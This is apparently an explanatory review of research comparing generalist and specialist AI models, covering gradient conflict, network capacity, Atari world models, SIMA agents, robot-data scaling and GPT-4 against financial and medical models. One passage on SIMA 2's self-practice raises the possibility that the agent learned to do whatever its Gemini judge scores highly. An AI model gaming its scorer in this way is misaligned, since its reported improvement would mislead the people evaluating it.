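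| Sun and colleagues, merged model | 5 computer programs | Merged model also learned from the specialists' successes and had more practice | Shared by 2.3 points |
| *UniDex-ViTac*, merged model | 10 objects for a robot hand | Specialists had privileged information and human movements to follow | Separate by 26 points |
| *UniDex-ViTac*, direct joint training | 10 objects for a robot hand | Same inputs and total number of updates; the shared score comes from the end of training, not a final test | Separate by about 38 points |

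## Why do tasks interfere, and does a larger network cure it?

A network that learned several tasks together from the start usually did a little worse than a separate agent for each task. There are three main explanations. The tasks may require opposite changes to the same weights, one task's large losses may dominate the training, or the network may be too small for all the tasks. A larger network directly addresses only the last of these.

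Two papers from 2020 shaped the modern discussion. In one, Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced PCGrad, which adjusts the updates from different tasks so that they conflict less. The other, the vision study by Standley and colleagues (first released in 2019), compared shared networks with specialists under fixed computing budgets.

### Opposing gradients

A task's *gradient* lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Suppose tasks A and B share two weights, with gradients (3, 4) and (3, −4). Lowering the first weight helps both tasks, but lowering the second helps A and hurts B.

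Researchers usually measure this conflict by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. They multiply the matching entries, add the results and divide by the product of the two lengths, which are both 5 here:

cosine = (3 × 3 + 4 × (−4)) ÷ (5 × 5) = −0.28

A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Both tasks can improve even when the cosine is negative. The two gradients add up to (6, 0), so the changes to the second weight cancel out. With a step size of 0.01, each loss still falls by about 0.18, compared with 0.25 if the task had trained alone.

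### Losses of unequal size

Now suppose B's loss is multiplied by ten, so its gradient is (30, −40). The cosine is still −0.28, but the sum is now (33, −36), and the same step raises A's loss by about 0.45. Researchers have to compare the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions to detect this problem.

PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other gradient. A's gradient becomes (3.84, 2.88) and B's becomes (38.4, −28.8). After a step along their sum, A's loss falls by about 0.23, and B keeps about 95% of its improvement. In practice the benefits are less clear. Pu and colleagues got inconsistent results when they adjusted updates this way on Atari. McLean and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Kurin and colleagues that such methods do not significantly outperform well-regularised baselines.

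PopArt and DreamerV3 take another approach and keep the losses on a similar scale from the start. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification method similar to DreamerV3's, in which the network assigns probabilities to possible future rewards. It also draws the same number of training samples from each task, because tasks with long episodes would otherwise supply more of the data.

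### Too little capacity

Dalla Riva's theorem implies that a generalist needs enough capacity to represent every distinction that any of its tasks depends on. Researchers test whether a network lacks that capacity by enlarging it and checking whether it catches up with specialists of the same size.

Lack of capacity can also cause gradient conflict, so finding a conflict doesn't rule out a capacity shortage. When training on two tasks has converged, their gradients add up to zero. Both gradients are zero if the network can do each task as well as possible, but if it has to compromise between them, the gradients are equal and opposite, with a cosine of −1.

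### One world model for 26 games

In May 2026, Kim published a study of how network size affects world models for 26 Atari games. For each game, Kim recorded 100,000 steps (about two hours) of play by a trained agent, which chose its actions randomly at first and gradually chose more of them using what it had learned. Kim then trained transformers to predict what would happen next in these recordings and measured their *validation loss*, the prediction error on data kept out of training.

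Kim first trained a separate model for each game, at sizes from 2 to 96 layers (about 6 million to 300 million parameters).

| As the network gets larger | Number of games | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling | 12 | Assault, Boxing, Private Eye |
| Loss soon levels off | 6 | Freeway, Seaquest |
| Loss eventually rises | 6 | Amidar, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man |
| Loss rises at middle sizes, then falls to its lowest | 2 | Pong, Qbert |

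In the maze game Amidar, models with 8 to 12 layers did best. Deeper models overfitted, matching the training recordings almost perfectly but predicting new data less well. Kim argues that these games are unusually hard to predict from so little data because they have several enemies moving independently or a ball whose path changes greatly after a tiny error.

Kim also claims that the models for these six games had not reached the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a network can fit its training data. Adding parameters often starts to help again beyond that size. But this explanation doesn't fit the results, since the deeper Amidar models already had almost no training error. The pattern is more reliable than the explanation, as Kim averaged eight runs for each setting.

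Kim then trained single networks on all 26 games, at five sizes up to about 1.2 billion parameters. The two smallest could not fit the training data. Among the other three, a larger network never did worse than a smaller one on any game, including the six games where larger specialists had done worse than smaller ones.

However, when Kim compared specialist and joint networks of equal size (24 layers) on four games, the specialist had the lower loss in all four. Kim attributes the gap to *capacity dilution*, since a specialist can use all its parameters for one game while the joint network has to spread them over 26.

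This comparison put the joint network at a considerable disadvantage. By the usual formula for transformers, a 24-layer network of this width has about 75 million parameters, so twenty-six specialists of that size would have almost 2 billion in total. One of the joint networks that failed to fit the training data had about 100 million. But Kim does not claim that a larger joint network closes the gap, and concludes that the specialists still had the lowest losses.

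### How joint training protects large networks

*Regularisation* is anything that discourages a network from memorising its training data. A large network can memorise accidental details of 100,000 steps of Amidar. When the same weights must also predict 25 other games, a change that fits one Amidar episode may worsen other predictions, so training should favour patterns that hold more widely. The joint network also has 26 times as much data, which makes memorisation harder.

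Kim tried to separate the effect of data variety from that of quantity by limiting the total data to 100,000 steps. With Amidar alone, the loss rose between 12 and 24 layers. When Kim replaced half the Amidar data with Assault data, the loss on Amidar kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Replacing half with data from Gopher, another game on which larger specialists did worse, delayed the rise less. Variety therefore seems to have an effect of its own, though Kim calls the result preliminary, and it covers only two pairs of games.

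Joint training can keep a network from getting worse as it grows without making it better than a specialist. Suppose a specialist's losses at three increasing sizes are 10, 8 and 9, and a joint network's are 14, 12 and 11. The joint network improves with each increase in size, but even its best loss is worse than all of the specialist's. The specialist's developers can avoid the rise in loss at the largest size by choosing the middle one.

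With joint training, researchers wouldn't have to find the right model size for each game. A world model's size affects how well agents play as well as how well the model predicts. In Amidar and Qbert, Kim found that agents played better after practising inside a 12-layer world model than inside a larger one. But Kim trained these agents only inside separate world models, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would play after practising inside the joint one.

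### Is capacity the main cause?

Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MoEMB*, tested both capacity and gradient conflict in embedding models, which turn images, text, videos and documents into lists of numbers so that a search system can find matching items. They fine-tuned some pretrained models on the full mixture of tasks and others, the specialists, on a single group of related tasks, either image classification or image retrieval. The scores below are averages over these two groups.

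| Pretrained model | Specialists | Generalist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 |
| 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
| 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion active at a time | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 |

The gap shrinks as the total number of parameters rises, as the capacity explanation predicts. But the largest generalist did not score highest. The gap is smaller in the last row than in the second because the specialists' score fell even more than the generalist's.

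Comparing the smallest and largest models gives better evidence for the capacity explanation. The largest is a mixture of experts, so it uses only slightly more computation per token than the smallest. The specialists scored the same with both, while the generalist gained 1.9 points from the larger one. The extra parameters seem to have helped only the generalist, which had many tasks to learn, although the smallest and largest models also differ in their pretraining.

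In image classification the gap fell from 4.2 points to 0.8, but in image retrieval it fell only from 1.9 to 1.5. Something other than total parameter count may cause most of the retrieval gap.

Cui and colleagues also measured gradient conflict between ten categories of tasks. They scored conflict as the size of the cosine between two gradients when it was negative, and as zero otherwise, so the two-weight example above would score 0.28. The average score was 0.020 and the maximum was 0.112, and they concluded that the generalist's penalty came mainly from limited capacity.

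This measurement is weaker evidence than the size comparison because most of it uses gradients with respect to the embeddings, which are the network's output. Two tasks can require unrelated changes to the output and still require opposite changes to the shared weights that produce it. Cui and colleagues also found even less conflict in the weights of the routers that choose between experts, but routers are only a small part of the network.

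A mixture of experts adds capacity and also lets different tasks use different weights, so the improvement that Pu and colleagues got from one in ScaleZero could have come from either effect. In MoEMB, separation by task seems less important, because the choice of experts depended mainly on whether the input was a photo, video, document or text, and hardly at all on the task. Training the routers to send conflicting tasks to different experts also made no meaningful difference.

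Extra parameters don't always add useful capacity. Cui and colleagues also copied parts of the 2-billion-parameter model to serve as experts, then fine-tuned the result. With four experts and roughly the same computation per token, the model scored 62.44, compared with 62.41 for the original design. With 32 experts, the score fell to 60.26. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning data were too limited to train a good router.

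### Larger critics

In reinforcement learning, the critic seems to need extra capacity more than the actor does. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, McLean and colleagues started with layers 1,024 units wide in both the actor and the critic. Narrowing the actor to 400 or even 200 units made little difference, but narrowing the critic to either width substantially reduced performance.

McLean and colleagues explain that the critic has to estimate future rewards for every task. This supports the capacity explanation, but they note that earlier work found a similar pattern with single tasks. Critics may therefore need more capacity than actors regardless of how many tasks they learn.

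*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) also argues for large multi-task critics. According to Kim, it combines greater capacity with regularisation and a categorical treatment of value, similar to Hidaoui and colleagues' classification method. The paper therefore supports a combination of remedies, one of which also deals with unequal rewards.

Having more tasks may in turn make large networks easier to train. McLean and colleagues found that large networks trained on few tasks showed signs of losing *plasticity*, the ability to keep learning, while networks of similar size trained on more tasks retained it. Variety also helped Kim's joint networks, in their case by guarding against overfitting.

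### Where larger networks stop helping

McLean and colleagues also saw diminishing returns as they enlarged their networks. Hidaoui and colleagues found that the gains sometimes stopped altogether. They trained teams of cooperating agents on recordings from four environments: a robot warehouse, a food-gathering game, a path-connecting puzzle and a simple battle game. Within each environment, the tasks differed in features such as layout and team size.

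In every environment except the warehouse, scores on both training and held-out tasks rose with network size up to a point and then levelled off, which Hidaoui and colleagues attribute to those tasks being easier. In the warehouse, where smaller networks had more room to improve, performance kept rising from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters.

In the warehouse, as the number of training tasks rose from one to eight with no increase in network size, scores on those tasks fell, while scores on held-out tasks rose almost steadily. Recording more episodes of the same tasks improved scores on those tasks but did little to improve scores on held-out ones. Korniak and colleagues found a similar trade-off between familiar and new tasks in simulated object-lifting.

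Hidaoui and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain why extra capacity has limits:

shortfall on a new task ≤ *e* + 2*Kd*

- The shortfall is the difference between the network's expected total reward and the best achievable.
- *e* is the largest shortfall on any training task.
- *d* is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, based on differences in rewards and in how the environment responds to actions.
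- *K* is the most that a policy's expected reward can change per unit of distance.

A larger network can reduce only *e*. If *e* is 0.2 and 2*Kd* is 0.3, the bound is 0.5, and even perfect performance on the training tasks would lower it only to 0.3. Lowering it further requires training tasks closer to the new one. The bound also assumes that expected reward changes smoothly from task to task, which Hidaoui and colleagues acknowledge may be false when tasks differ abruptly in structure.

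The theorem's bound applies equally to a collection of specialists. Its proof uses only the policy's performance on the nearest training task, so the specialist for that task satisfies the same bound. If interference makes the generalist worse on familiar tasks, the specialist's bound is lower. The generalist's practical advantage is that nobody has to work out which training task is nearest.

### Removing a penalty is not building a lead

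Extra capacity can bring a generalist closer to matching specialists. In MoEMB the gap shrank from 3.0 points to 1.1, but the generalist never took the lead. To beat equally large specialists, it would have to learn something useful from the other tasks that the specialists did not learn from their own data. The theories of transfer allow for this when tasks share structure and data are limited. A larger network can't create that shared structure, though it may be necessary to exploit it.

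DreamerV3 showed that specialists can benefit from larger networks too. In MoEMB, the generalist with 9 billion parameters beat the specialists with 2 billion by 1.7 points, but lost to specialists of its own size by 1.9 points. Gato's robot arm also showed that there are practical limits on size, although a mixture of experts eases them.

Capacity can contribute to a compounding advantage only if each additional task needs fewer parameters than the one before. Researchers could test this directly by finding the smallest network that matches specialist models on one task, then on ten, then on 100.

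Kim's results also give a rough estimate of the network size needed to fit the training data. A joint network needed between 100 million and 200 million parameters for 26 games, or about 4 million to 8 million per game. A network for Amidar alone needed between about 6 million and 13 million. This suggests that joint training saves a modest number of parameters at most, especially since Amidar is one of the harder games to predict. Two data points, one game and 26, are too few to show whether the number of parameters needed per game would keep falling as more games were added.

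## Does broad experience help robots and game-playing agents with new tasks?

Generalists tend to match specialists at best on tasks they have trained for. Nobody has trained a specialist for a new task yet, so a benefit that grows with experience should appear there first. The early evidence was mixed. Broad pretraining helped Gato on two of its four held-out tasks and hurt it on one, while pretraining on 41 Atari games gave the Multi-Game Decision Transformer a better start on five others. Researchers have since run larger tests with 3D games and robots.

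### One agent for many 3D games

Google DeepMind's SIMA agent follows short instructions, such as "go to the spaceship", inside 3D games. Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, trained it to imitate recordings of people playing. It receives the same screen image as a human player and responds with key presses and mouse movements, so it needs no redesign for a new game. They tested it on 1,485 tasks in four commercial games and three research environments.

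SIMA's developers also trained a specialist for each environment, using only that environment's data. SIMA did 67% better than the specialists on average, and its lead was statistically significant in all seven environments. This is much stronger evidence of positive transfer than the narrow leads of ScaleZero and SEAgent. Each specialist had the same data for its environment as SIMA did, and the same pretrained components for processing images. Extra training can't explain SIMA's lead, because almost all the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, and SIMA's were divided among many environments while each specialist's were all spent on one.

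The 67% figure is an average of ratios, so a few weak specialists can make the generalist's lead look very large. For example, if a generalist raises the success rate from 10% to 25% in one game and from 60% to 66% in another, the improvements are 150% and 10%, which average 80%. The average success rate, however, rises only from 35% to 45.5%.

Some of the specialists may also have overfitted. Abi Raad and colleagues worried about this for Goat Simulator 3, where they had little data, so they tested that specialist every 200,000 steps and kept the best version, from step 400,000. They didn't do this for the other six. Kim found that joint training protects large world models from overfitting, and this may explain part of SIMA's lead. That would still be a benefit of joint training, but developers of specialists could get some of it by stopping training earlier.

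To test transfer to new games, the researchers trained more agents, each on all the environments except one, and tested each agent on the one left out. These agents did almost as well as the specialist in some environments and better in others. They were better than the specialists at skills that work similarly in many games, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, but worse at actions specific to that game.

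In some environments, the newcomer wasn't completely new to the game left out, because its image-processing components had already trained on pictures from it. They hadn't trained on pictures from Goat Simulator 3, and the newcomer still performed about as well as the specialist there. However, that specialist was easy to match because it had little data to learn from. The newcomer did especially well in WorldLab, a research environment, but the test there included many general skills, and some of the specialist's data came from older versions of it.

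Experience from outside games helped too. When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced SIMA's pretrained image components with a network trained from scratch, performance fell overall, and the drop was significant in four of the seven environments. Still, SIMA succeeded only 34% of the time on a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, compared with 60% for experienced players.

The experiments compare training on one environment with training on nearly all of them. They show that training on more environments helped, but they don't show whether the benefit was still growing at the sixth or seventh environment or had levelled off after the second.

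### SIMA 2 and unfamiliar games

SIMA Team (2025), in *SIMA 2*, built the next version of SIMA on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model for language and images. They fine-tuned a small Gemini model on human play from ten environments, mixed with data similar to Gemini's original training data, and then trained it with reinforcement learning in those environments. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA in the same environments.

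SIMA 2 also beat the original SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each of two games that neither agent had practised. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that became available in 2024, and the other was Minecraft, where the test used 50 types of task from a benchmark called MineDojo. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of those types, while the original SIMA did so in two, harvesting dirt and fighting spiders.

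Minecraft was new to SIMA 2 only in a limited sense, because the internet is full of writing and pictures about the game. The SIMA Team chose it partly to see whether the agent could use what Gemini already knew. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because it is so recent.

First-time players succeeded on about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team suggests that the agent's initial ability is approaching a human newcomer's, but warns against reading too much into direct comparisons. The human figures come from first attempts only, and the team notes that players learn the basics of a game within two or three tasks.

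It is hard to tell which part of SIMA 2's experience mattered. Gemini models without the game training succeeded on only 3.2% to 7.0% of tasks in the ten training environments, so general knowledge was not enough by itself. Judging by the original SIMA's results, game experience without Gemini wasn't enough either, but SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning, which the original lacked. To isolate the value of playing many games, researchers would have to fine-tune the same Gemini model on one, three, and ten games and test each version in ASKA.

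The game training also weakened some of the model's other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. SIMA Team call these reductions modest, but a drop of almost a fifth seems substantial for a model whose appeal is its generality, especially since they had mixed in general data to prevent such losses.

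SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores video of the attempts from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA, it initially passed fewer than a quarter, with 50 as the passing score. After several rounds of training, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

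The Gemini model that gave these scores also supplied the training signal, so the agent may have partly learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. A test in which people instructed the agent to work through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings is more convincing. After practising, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that produces 3D environments on demand. Its scores then improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Its skills therefore transferred to new surroundings, although most of the tasks only involved finding and reaching something. Self-practice could let the agent learn new games without human recordings. The experiments don't measure whether the agent needs less practice for each new game as it learns more of them.

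### Sharing data between robots

Robot data are harder to collect than game recordings because someone usually has to operate a real machine. Each laboratory has only a few robots, and their arms, grippers and cameras differ from those in other laboratories. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) tested whether laboratories could still learn from one another's data. The project's 21 institutions pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot.

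Pooling data helped laboratories that had little of their own. For laboratories that already had plenty, the result depended on the size of the network, and a small network could not make good use of the additional data. Both findings fit the earlier theory and evidence on scarce data and network capacity.

When the company Physical Intelligence introduced its robot model π0, it argued that a generalist robot model could learn a new skill from a modest amount of data, as a person does by drawing on a lifetime of experience. It pointed to language models, which it said had outperformed specialised language systems at their own tasks.

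The company's next model, *π0.5* (2025), is described in its title as having "open-world generalization", meaning that a robot should cope with places and objects it has not encountered before. It is a *vision-language-action model* built on a network pretrained on images and text, with an added component, the action expert, that turns the network's output into movements. Such models can attempt many tasks immediately, but Korniak and colleagues note that they are often too unreliable to use without further training.

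### What do half a million hours of robot data buy?

The company Generalist AI makes the strongest public claims about the effect of more robot data. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recorded physical work in homes, warehouses and other workplaces. The company reported these results itself.

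According to the company, models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving. The company measured this by how accurately each model predicted the next action in a long task that was absent from its training data. This agrees with the result from *Open X-Embodiment* that small networks can't absorb a large, varied collection of robot data.

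The company also pretrained models on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining lowered the prediction error on all 16. The relationship followed a *power law*:

error = (*k* ÷ *D*)^*α*

- *D* is the amount of pretraining data.
- *k* and *α* are constants that the company fits for each set of tasks.

Under a power law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage, which would be about 7% if *α* were 0.1. But each doubling requires twice as much new data as the last. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist AI was collecting, the first doubling from 270,000 hours would take 27 weeks and the second 54. The company says its collection is accelerating, which could shorten those times. Even so, each extra hour of data would help less than the one before, so a power law isn't evidence of a compounding advantage.

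Prediction error is also an imperfect guide to success. Abi Raad and colleagues found that, beyond the most basic skills, an agent's accuracy at predicting human actions was at most weakly related to how well it played. Generalist AI did run tests on real robots, in which evaluators compared models without knowing which was which. More pretraining raised success rates when the models had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, up to 99% in some cases, required both the full pretraining and more than 550 hours of task-specific data, so broad experience didn't replace specialised training where high reliability mattered. The company doesn't describe a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the 550 hours alone, so the size of the generalist's advantage with that much data is unknown.

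Generalist AI concludes that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the volume, but its figures are less clear. It compared pretraining data from several suppliers, ranging from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing anything they liked. For one supplier, the free-form recordings led to prediction errors only 0.6% to 1.0% lower than the task-specific ones. Combining the free-form recordings with an intermediate type made the errors about 3% higher than using either alone, but the combination scored 2.5% to 7% better on a second measure, which penalises a model for proposing actions far from the recorded one. The company doesn't give the size of each data set, so it is hard to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

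In April 2026 Generalist AI announced a successor, GEN-1, which it trained from scratch on half a million hours of data. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports the company's claim of 99% success on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks". The same month, Physical Intelligence announced π0.7 and described it as "a step-change in generalization".

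Other groups are working with very large collections. Korniak and colleagues cite a Xiaomi model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world robot data, a Dyna Robotics project with a "1-million-hour scaling law" in its title, and EgoScale, which uses first-person human recordings to teach robots dexterous movements. Growing a collection from thousands of hours to hundreds of thousands usually adds both more examples and more kinds of task. Testing the third claim, that the benefit grows with task diversity, therefore requires controlling which tasks enter the training set.

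### From one practice task to 144

Korniak and colleagues had that control because they worked in simulation. They started with π0.5 and had it practise picking up household objects in MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated homes. Each task was to lift one object in one scene, and each training set combined equal numbers of objects and scenes.

| Tasks | Objects × scenes per object | Objects added | Practice attempts per task | Total attempts |
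|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | Box or spatula | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 × 2 | Both box and spatula | 200 | 800 |
| 16 | 4 × 4 | Cup, tissue paper | 200 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 8 × 8 | Boiler, ladle, pot, spoon | 200 | 12,800 |
| 144 | 12 × 12 | Shaker, soap dispenser, mug, fruit and vegetables | 300 | 43,200 |

The last row applies to two of the three training methods. Those methods were still improving after ten rounds of practice on 144 tasks, so the researchers gave them 15 rounds. The largest run therefore had 216 times as much practice as a single-task run, and some of the improvement at the end of the curve may come from the extra rounds.

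The three methods differ in what they learn from practice:

- *Filtered fine-tuning* trains the robot model to imitate its own successful attempts.
- *Best-of-N* leaves the robot model unchanged. At each decision, the model proposes 32 possible short sequences of movements, and a critic trained on the practice attempts picks the most promising one.
- *OGPO* also trains a critic, but then uses its estimates to train the robot model to produce better movements itself.

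On the practised tasks, OGPO worked best and filtered fine-tuning worst. With several tasks, OGPO led filtered fine-tuning by 43 to 50 percentage points and Best-of-N led it by 15 to 21. Single-task experts still did slightly better than the jointly trained models. Joint practice on 16 tasks cut training steps by a factor of 2.9, but this was measured only with Best-of-N, so it may not hold for OGPO.

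The unfamiliar tasks involved either new scenes or new objects. The new-scene test used eight scenes for each object in the training set, so its results became harder to compare across runs as more objects were added. The new-object test always used the same six objects, in eight scenes each. π0.5 initially succeeded about 30% of the time on both tests. Its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and 39 with new objects, to almost 90% and almost 70% respectively.

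The paper attributes most of this transfer to the critic. Best-of-N doesn't change the robot model, so its improvement on new objects must come from the critic's ability to judge movements it hasn't seen. Filtered fine-tuning made the model worse on most new objects, even with many practice tasks.

Filtered fine-tuning changed the whole robot model, while OGPO changed only the action expert, which complicates this explanation. To check how much this mattered, Korniak and colleagues restricted filtered fine-tuning to the action expert in a run with 64 tasks. Performance on new objects then fell by 2.2 points instead of 10.6, but the model learned the practised tasks less well. Changing less of the network prevented most of the damage but didn't produce the transfer that the critic methods achieved.

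### Similar tasks help most

The gains varied widely between objects. With OGPO, success with forks and knives rose substantially as the number of training tasks increased from one to four. From four tasks on, every training set included spatulas, which need a similar grasp. Success levelled off at 64 tasks. The objects added after that were shakers, soap dispensers, mugs, and fruit and vegetables, and the researchers suggest that training on these does little to help a robot pick up a fork.

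The same additions helped with bottle-shaped objects. When the number of tasks rose from 64 to 144, Best-of-N's success rate rose from 29% to 42% with atomisers and from 24% to 44% with wine bottles. OGPO improved from 42% to 58% with atomisers but only from 9% to 12% with wine bottles, still well below the original model. Practising with a similar object evidently doesn't guarantee transfer if training has also damaged the model's earlier abilities.

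A smaller experiment tests similarity more directly. The researchers trained on a single object, either a box or a spatula, and then tested with a knife. Training on the spatula helped more than training on the box for both critic methods, but not for filtered fine-tuning.

These results fit the bound by Hidaoui and colleagues, in which the shortfall on a new task depends on how far that task is from the nearest training task. Adding soap dispensers to the training set brings it closer to wine bottles but no closer to forks. Going from 64 tasks to 144 added only four objects, and whether those four help depends on what the robot has to pick up next.

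To separate variety from quantity, Korniak and colleagues compared two sets of eight tasks. One had a single object in eight scenes, and the other had eight objects in one scene each. Training on the varied scenes gave results 6.6 points better in new scenes, and training on the varied objects gave results 9.4 points better with new objects. More practice can't explain these differences, since the number of tasks was the same, but they are much smaller than the gains of 39 and 58 points in the main experiment, which combined more variety with more practice.

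On the LIBERO benchmark, training on up to 64 tasks with either Best-of-N or filtered fine-tuning did not improve performance on unfamiliar tasks, which often involve different movements and goals, not just a new object to lift. Best-of-N caused very little forgetting, while filtered fine-tuning caused a lot. When trained on all 64 tasks, Best-of-N barely beat the original model even on those tasks. But the researchers didn't run this test with OGPO, the method that had done best in MolmoSpaces, so a better method might still produce some transfer.

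### Does the benefit keep growing?

The third claim holds up well for picking up objects in simulated homes, over the range tested. Performance on unfamiliar tasks rose as the training set grew from one task to 144, and the comparison of equal-sized sets shows that variety contributed to the gain. SIMA's lead over its specialists suggests that varied training can also help across quite different games, but nobody has measured how performance on unfamiliar tasks changes as more games are added to the training set.

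The growth has limits. Most steps in the MolmoSpaces experiment multiplied the number of tasks by four, so even a steady rise per step would mean that each added task contributes less. Performance with some objects had already stopped improving, and LIBERO showed no growth. All the practice and testing took place in simulation. The researchers also chose tasks on which π0.5 already had some success, so the results don't show whether a robot could use this method to learn a task at which it initially never succeeds.

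The growing benefit also does not show a growing lead over specialists. A model that has practised 144 other tasks is much better at lifting a knife than one that has practised only with a box, but the relevant specialist is one that has practised with the knife. On practised tasks, the single-task experts slightly outperformed the generalist.

Korniak and colleagues also came close to testing whether learning earlier tasks reduces the training needed for later ones, as a compounding advantage requires. They took a critic trained on 64 tasks, continued training it on unfamiliar ones, and compared it with a new critic that started from random weights. The pretrained critic began with a much higher success rate, but the new critic caught up after one round of practice and did better from then on, both in new scenes and with new objects.

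The researchers suggest that the experienced critic may have lost plasticity. But McLean and colleagues found that training on more tasks helped networks keep their plasticity, so this explanation needs a direct test. The result concerns only the critic, since both versions of the critic worked with the same pretrained π0.5. It still counts against a compounding advantage, because the critic with experience of 64 tasks started ahead on new tasks but did not learn them faster.

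Generalist AI's announcements seem to suggest the opposite. The company's 2025 robot tests used 5.6 hours of task-specific data. Robotics & Automation News reports its claim that GEN-1 needs about one hour of robot data for a new task, and Generalist AI says a later model, GEN-1.5, can learn a task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. These figures would show a large fall in *c*(*n*), the resources needed to add one more task, if they described the same tasks at the same success rate, but the company doesn't present them as a controlled comparison. A 12-second demonstration may be enough for a simple movement but not a complicated one. The models also differ in design and amount of training data, so a lower requirement could come from better engineering as well as broader experience.

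## Have general-purpose language models overtaken specialised ones?

Physical Intelligence cites language models as a precedent for generalist robots. The best-known cases of a general-purpose language model beating a specialised one come from finance, medicine and programming contests between 2023 and 2025. The winning generalist usually had a larger network or more training than the specialist it beat, so its win doesn't show that learning many subjects gave it the advantage. Newer models have since replaced the ones involved, but the same problem affects later comparisons.

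Here a generalist is a language model trained on broad text, and a specialist is a model for one task or field, such as medicine.

### Finance and medicine in 2023

The financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters, on a mix of financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general-purpose model. The comparison also included older general-purpose models and small models trained for a single task. The scores below are out of 100.

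| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | BLOOM (older generalist, 176 billion parameters) | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 53.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 76.5 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 55.6 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial data | 76.5 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 61.2 |

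GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks, in one case by 33 points. But BloombergGPT beat BLOOM on all four with less than a third of the parameters. Training on financial text seems to have helped more than extra size among models of that generation, but GPT-4 was enough better in general to overcome this advantage. Li, Chan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from varied training.

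The small models did better than GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. The best model at finding names was a conditional random field, a statistical method much simpler than a language model. It scored 82.7 after training on financial agreements similar to those in the test, but only 17.2 after training on a different kind of text. GPT-4 scored 36.1 without seeing any examples, so the conditional random field beat it only when trained on text similar to the test.

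In medicine, the specialist was Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of the general-purpose model PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% when its prompt contained five solved examples. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, works as follows:

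1. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for each question in the benchmark's training set. The researchers discard the reasoning if it leads to a wrong answer.
2. For each test question, a search program finds the five most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the test question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer counts.

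With Medprompt, GPT-4 matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on all nine medical data sets. It had trailed on seven, tied on one and led on one by 0.1 points with the plain five-example prompt. Extra attempts at each question don't explain the win, because Med-PaLM 2 also called the model repeatedly, up to 44 times per question.

However, GPT-4 relied on medical training questions with known answers, which it received in the prompt. The two systems also started from different base models. The result shows that a strong generalist can overtake a specialist without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning GPT-4 on medicine might still have helped. Nori and colleagues think fine-tuning and prompting may work well together.

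### Programming contests and mathematics

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares three OpenAI models. The first, o1, is a general-purpose model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is o1 with further training on coding problems, built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, is a later general-purpose model. The ratings below come from simulated contests on the website Codeforces.

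| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, further training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, submitting only programs that pass the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full contest procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | 2724 |

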